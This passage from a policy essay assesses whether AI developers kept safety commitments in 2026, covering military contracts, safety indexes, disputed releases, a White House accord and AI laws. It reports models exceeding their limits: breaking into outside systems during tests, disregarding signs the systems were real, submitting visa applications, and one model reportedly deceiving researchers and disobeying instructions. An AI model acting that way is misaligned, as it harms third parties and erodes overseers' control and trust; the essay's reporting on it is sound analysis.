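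The companies' bans on military use had become more expensive to keep, because the government was now a potential customer and rivals were willing to serve it. None of the companies had found military AI to be less harmful than it once feared. Anthropic kept some limits, and in early 2026 it still refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

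Entrenchment may be more a result of these reversals than their cause. Companies began to drop their bans before the armed forces relied on their models. But once an army builds its planning around a model, it will struggle to give that model up, and its government will depend on the developer.

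## Do AI developers keep their commitments when it is costly?

Published frameworks alone don't show how developers behave, because a developer can weaken a promise without changing its conduct or break a promise without revising it. Two large reviews have tried to assess conduct across the industry, and a few individual decisions show what developers did when a limit conflicted with launching a product or serving a customer.

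### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far 16 companies had carried out the eight commitments of 2023. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

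The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. This resembles the gap between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, but the date of signing probably matters less here than the kind of company. Six of the July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for developers of the most advanced models, and each scored at least 60%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect models from theft made little sense for them.

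That promise produced the worst results. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17% on securing their weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section puts the average at 22.9%, but 17% is the figure that matches its scores for individual companies.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that a company guarded its weights, not that the weights were unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. Other scores are too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, partly because those that make no such content passed automatically. The eight that do make it averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnership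 with the child-safety group Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation of children.

The study measures disclosure more than conduct, and it covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether either was improving. It also cannot show what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The contrast between this reporting and weight security still fits Trout's expectation that competition favours the precautions customers notice.

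### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a better idea of the trend, because the institute has published four editions and kept most of the questions the same. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. It used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

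| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got lower grades, and one got a higher grade. Some of these changes are tiny. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage in the Index still lists its grade as a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious safety incidents and the other on military use. Both new indicators cover subjects on which several companies have poor records, so a company's grade could fall even if its behavior didn't change.

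The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes developers who publish their models' weights, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. The grades are expert judgements, and a panel less worried about catastrophe would probably have given different ones.

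The finding that four leading companies weakened their pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. One reviewer even thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But a weaker pledge about future models is poor evidence of how a company treats the models it already sells.

### Three disputed releases

More direct evidence comes from releases that critics think broke a company's existing rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases, and Gallagher describes three of them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

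In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. Critics say that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied to the critics that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

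OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own model the high rating, since it could have avoided the issue by rating the model lower. Its defence is still weak. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If the need for safeguards depends on that ability, OpenAI has no good basis for deciding that a model can go without them. The wording may have been careless, but OpenAI resolved the doubt in its own favour when it had a product ready, and no independent body could overrule it.

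Google's case depends on whether it had launched a new model. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out additional evaluations and found no safety reason to hold the update back. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

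The inference is plausible but unproven, and some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning rather than a new model. But Google's promise applies to any material increase in performance, whichever model produced it. If Google did carry out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test and failed only to share the results with outsiders. The two replies seem somewhat inconsistent, though, because a company that thought the old tests were sufficient had little reason to run new ones.

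xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule that left less room for interpretation. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A rule that fails within a week was probably never a real constraint, and entrenchment had no time to weaken it.

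All three companies chose the interpretation of their rules that let the launch go ahead. Holden Karnofsky has described the same temptation at Anthropic, where he says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. These cases don't show how often companies break their rules, because a watchdog looks for breaches and has little reason to record launches that complied.

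### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic had much more to lose by keeping its commitments in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company's contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

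A Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose without restrictions from its supplier, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). On the Pentagon's account, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses Claude than about the uses themselves. A contractual limit would still matter if the military's plans or the law changed.

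President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic had said before the formal notice arrived that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses Anthropic described when it sued. The company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from Pentagon contracts. A partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which removed more than $100 million in expected sales. Over 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's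 actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic was asking a court to stop this harm, so it had a reason to make the losses sound large. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue that spring at close to $20 billion a year, so the direct loss of $150 million was less than 1% of revenue. A loss of $2 billion would have been about 10%. The greater danger was that other customers would leave to stay on good terms with the government.

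The courts have disagreed about whether the punishment was lawful. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one, over a designation under a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court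 to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit and keep employees who care about safety, and it may have reassured customers who worry about surveillance, but neither benefit is easy to measure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still describes the dispute as a danger to investors. In its October share prospectus, the company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who delay purchases or go elsewhere. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so this does not prove that the refusal caused a net loss. But Anthropic kept its limits after it had seen the consequences, which makes the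 refusal the best evidence that a developer's restraint can survive a serious cost to its business.

Anthropic defended narrow limits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company was proud to have supported the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised this military work, citing a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can keep its remaining limits while the activities those limits allow become much more dangerous.

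The dispute also complicates the idea that entrenchment frees a developer to relax. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, so the military already depended on Claude to some extent. That dependence gave the Pentagon a reason to demand fewer limits but did not protect Anthropic from losing the business. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

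### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, less than two months after deleting its pause commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had identified thousands of them across virtually every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave cybersecurity professionals access so that they could strengthen their defences first. The weaker written policy evidently did not immediately lead to weaker practice.

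Withholding Mythos was also good advertising for Anthropic, because customers who hear that a model is too dangerous to sell may assume it is very capable and want its successor. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision unusual for a company worth about $380 billion that was preparing to sell shares, but thought it could pay off in the long run. Anthropic also had much to lose if criminals used its newest product to attack a bank or a hospital just before the share sale. This restraint, unlike the Pentagon refusal, may therefore have cost the company little or nothing over the year.

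The restriction did not last long. On 28 May, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models with similar abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released one of them, Fable 5, in June. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released it because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

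Better safeguards against the danger a limit addresses are a legitimate reason to lift it. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards and had a strong commercial interest in finding them adequate. The Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security. The order does not establish that the safeguards were inadequate, since the government may have had other concerns.

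OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full in 2019, while Anthropic kept Mythos's abilities from the public for about two months. By that measure developers have become less patient, but the measure leaves out cost and risk. A month's delay costs a company with billions of dollars in sales far more than it cost OpenAI in 2019, when it had almost no customers. A long delay was also easier to justify in 2026, because Mythos could already break into real systems.

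### Which precautions have lasted

Developers seem to have made more progress on some types of safety measures than others, although nobody has tracked each precaution consistently enough to be sure. They publish more about their models and test for more dangers than they did in 2023. In the 2026 Index, the leading three companies earned their best grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their worst grades, all D+ or lower, were for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

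Even the testing is weaker where it would slow a company down. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had already been using a model widely for some time when outsiders finished testing it. Tests that finish this late can still delay a public launch, but they cannot prevent harm from that internal use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also offer to pay some of their outside testers, which may make the testers less willing to report unfavorable results. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause serious harm. Such trials are slow, as Anthropic found with its inconclusive laboratory study.

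AI developers have most clearly loosened their limits on whom they will serve. The four leading American developers have all relaxed their earlier bans on military work, though Anthropic refused to give up two prohibitions. Developers' willingness to hold back a product is harder to judge. Anthropic did so with Mythos and again in November, while OpenAI, Google and xAI went ahead with disputed releases. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

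Entrenchment does not explain this pattern well. If it were the main cause, the developers hardest to replace should be the least careful. In both reviews the largest American developers did best, and xAI and DeepSeek, neither of which is as hard to replace as OpenAI, fell most in the Index. Large companies can afford more safety staff and face more questions from journalists, which may hide some effect of entrenchment. A developer could also get a high grade while slowly becoming less careful. Still, competition fits the individual cases better than entrenchment does. The disputed releases came from companies competing to launch stronger models, and the precautions that have lasted are mostly those a developer can take without letting a rival get ahead.

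## Have accidents and new laws pushed AI developers back towards restraint?

In the second half of 2026, models from several developers broke into other organizations' computer systems, while people and companies came to depend more on AI. The period is therefore a useful test of whether entrenchment erodes restraint. If entrenchment had made developers careless, embarrassing accidents should have changed their behavior little, because customers and governments still could not easily do without AI. Accidents could bring back some restraint if it had instead weakened because of competition or a fading threat of regulation.

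### The 2026 break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these four cases.

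Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's best-known incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. That break-in set off the latest push for safety measures, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

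These accidents did far less damage than a reactor meltdown or a gas leak. But all four leading American developers had one within a few months, so none could easily win customers by presenting itself as the safe alternative. Companies also have a stronger reason to protect their industry's reputation when they have all had the same kind of accident than when only one has.

On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began entering outside systems. Duball adds that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing lacked appropriate security checks. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI knew enough to worry, but the company put speed first. Competition explains this better than entrenchment does. However, an accident makes earlier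 warnings look wiser, and journalists have little reason to look for warnings that came to nothing.

### Calls to slow down and a cancelled model

By September several developers, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier models. The leading developers had earlier said they would support this only under a verifiable agreement that included their foreign rivals.

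A developer may be sincere in setting such conditions, but it doesn't have to slow down until everyone else agrees. For example, if six developers each had an 80% chance of accepting a particular slowdown and decided independently, the chance that all six would accept is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and their governments would still have to agree. In practice each acceptance would probably make the next more likely, but a developer can still call for a slowdown in public without much risk of having to carry it out.

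*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of regulatory threats, an organized movement like this makes it easier to campaign for new laws, so an industry has to show more restraint to prevent such a campaign.

OpenAI took one step that did not depend on its rivals. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI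 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The cancellation is evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. But customers would not want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. The delay was also short, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by early December.

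Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If investors were willing to pay that much, they had not lost confidence in OpenAI because of the break-ins. A shortage of money was probably not the reason the company became more cautious.

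### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
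2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

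None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The accord provides for more checking than the Seoul commitments of 2024 did, especially by boards and auditors, but leaves out the promise to stop that those commitments contained. Developers had made much the same change when they rewrote their own safety frameworks.

Supporters see the accord as a sensible alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step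 in many ways but thinks it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start.

Critics doubt that self-policing can work. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the broadcaster NPR that reducing AI's harms requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects more narrowly that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls, keep the largest risks out of the audit and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

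The chemical industry's record supports Desai's concern, since outside audits of companies' procedures had no detectable effect there. Auditors under the accord likewise assess whether a company's controls work, not whether its models are safe enough to release. They report their findings to the company's own board. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, could back up its findings by threatening suspension.

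The companies gave up little by signing the accord, and Congress put little pressure on them to give up more. Trump opposed federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Companies should promise less when the threat of legislation is weak, and the accord fits that prediction. It also gave the president a public success, which may have mattered to companies that sell to the government or want permission to build data centres.

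### Has anyone carried out the accord?

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

The task force had already told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They also planned a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).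 But the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The warning did not specify a penalty, but the government has other ways to hurt a developer. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February, the government cut it off without needing a new AI law. Companies may therefore see a White House request as not entirely optional. This gives the accord some force but also makes it dependent on what a particular administration wants.

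The accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed the deadlines below, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Step for each company | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
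| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum standards for the controls, set by the company itself | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, as an aim only | End of January 2027 |

In early December none of these deadlines had arrived, so the dates were the main sign that anyone was carrying out the accord. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the minimum standards are internal. The promise about the board is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a committee meet.

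The accord should also change some companies more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had staff who tested and monitored their models, so forming an internal team may add little there. It could matter more at xAI, which received an F in the July AI Safety Index.

### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the accord. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

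OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A capability limit would presumably set the lowest perplexity a model could reach before its developer had to show that the next safeguards were ready.

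Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

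The proposed shared limit is more promising than another set of separate company policies, because no developer would have to hold back while its competitors pressed ahead. It would still need a measure that developers cannot easily game, someone to check the results and a penalty for exceeding it. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also violate antitrust law unless the government approved it. If proving that safeguards are adequate is expensive, the leading companies could afford it more easily than smaller rivals, which would give them a commercial reason to support the limit.

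### What the law requires

The law now requires some of what AI developers once promised voluntarily. A law can set a minimum level of safety for every company, or it can require each company to publish a safety policy and follow it. Under the second kind of law, a company commits an offence if it breaks its policy, but it remains free to promise less in that policy.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly takes the second approach. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes any important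 change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic deleted its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI earned that much about every 13 minutes in July, based on Sacra's revenue estimate. A finding that a company broke the law could still embarrass it and help people who sue it. The law also makes it riskier for a company to have a strong policy and ignore it, but that gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend a weaker one.

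Events in 2026 exposed two gaps in SB 53. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if this causes death or injury, so developers may not have had to report many of the break-ins. Its duties for individual models also apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold if Kaplan counted every stage of training that the law counts.

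The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

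The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but a company cannot remove its duty to reduce risk by rewriting its own policy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

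Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept and promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. This resembles the earlier pause commitments. Companies still set their own criteria and can revise them, but they must explain them to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

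| Rule | Does it fix a level of safety? | Can a company weaken its own limits? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No; a company must publish and follow its own framework | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, after the amendments | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| EU AI Act | Partly; it requires companies to reduce serious risks but sets no numerical limit | Yes, but the legal duty remains |
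| EU code of practice | No; signatories set their own criteria and must stop if a model fails them | Yes, but they must justify the change to the AI Office |

### The suspended model and the lawsuits

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a model it had released only days earlier. This was the American government's most forceful intervention of the year, and it did not come from a law written for frontier AI. In the same month Trump signed a separate order that invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable cyber models. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

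The suspension shows that a government can stop a product even after customers have started using it, so entrenchment did not fully protect Anthropic. But an order against one model does not set a standard for other developers, and it does not restore voluntary restraint, because Anthropic had no choice. The suspension also kept this line of models off the market only briefly. By November, Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

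Lawsuits also put pressure on developers, and companies cannot remove that pressure by editing a policy. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the break-in violated the state's computer-fraud law and that the model's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If courts accept this, developers will have to pay for some of the harm their models cause even if they followed their own frameworks. Anthropic already warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and says it is unclear which laws apply to harm done by chatbots. Liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything a company owns.

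### Congress after the elections

Federal legislation became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reached a similar view in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) but noted that a strong bill would still need Trump's signature. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

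OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and the six companies signed the accord while Congress was still deadlocked, so the break-ins and the bad publicity probably mattered more than the threat of federal law. Anthropic's six-week delay in releasing new models, OpenAI's proposed limits and the accord's first deadlines all came in the month after the elections, when the developers faced both pressures. Their restraint increased even though they had become no easier to replace, but so far it has mostly consisted of short delays and promises that are not yet due.
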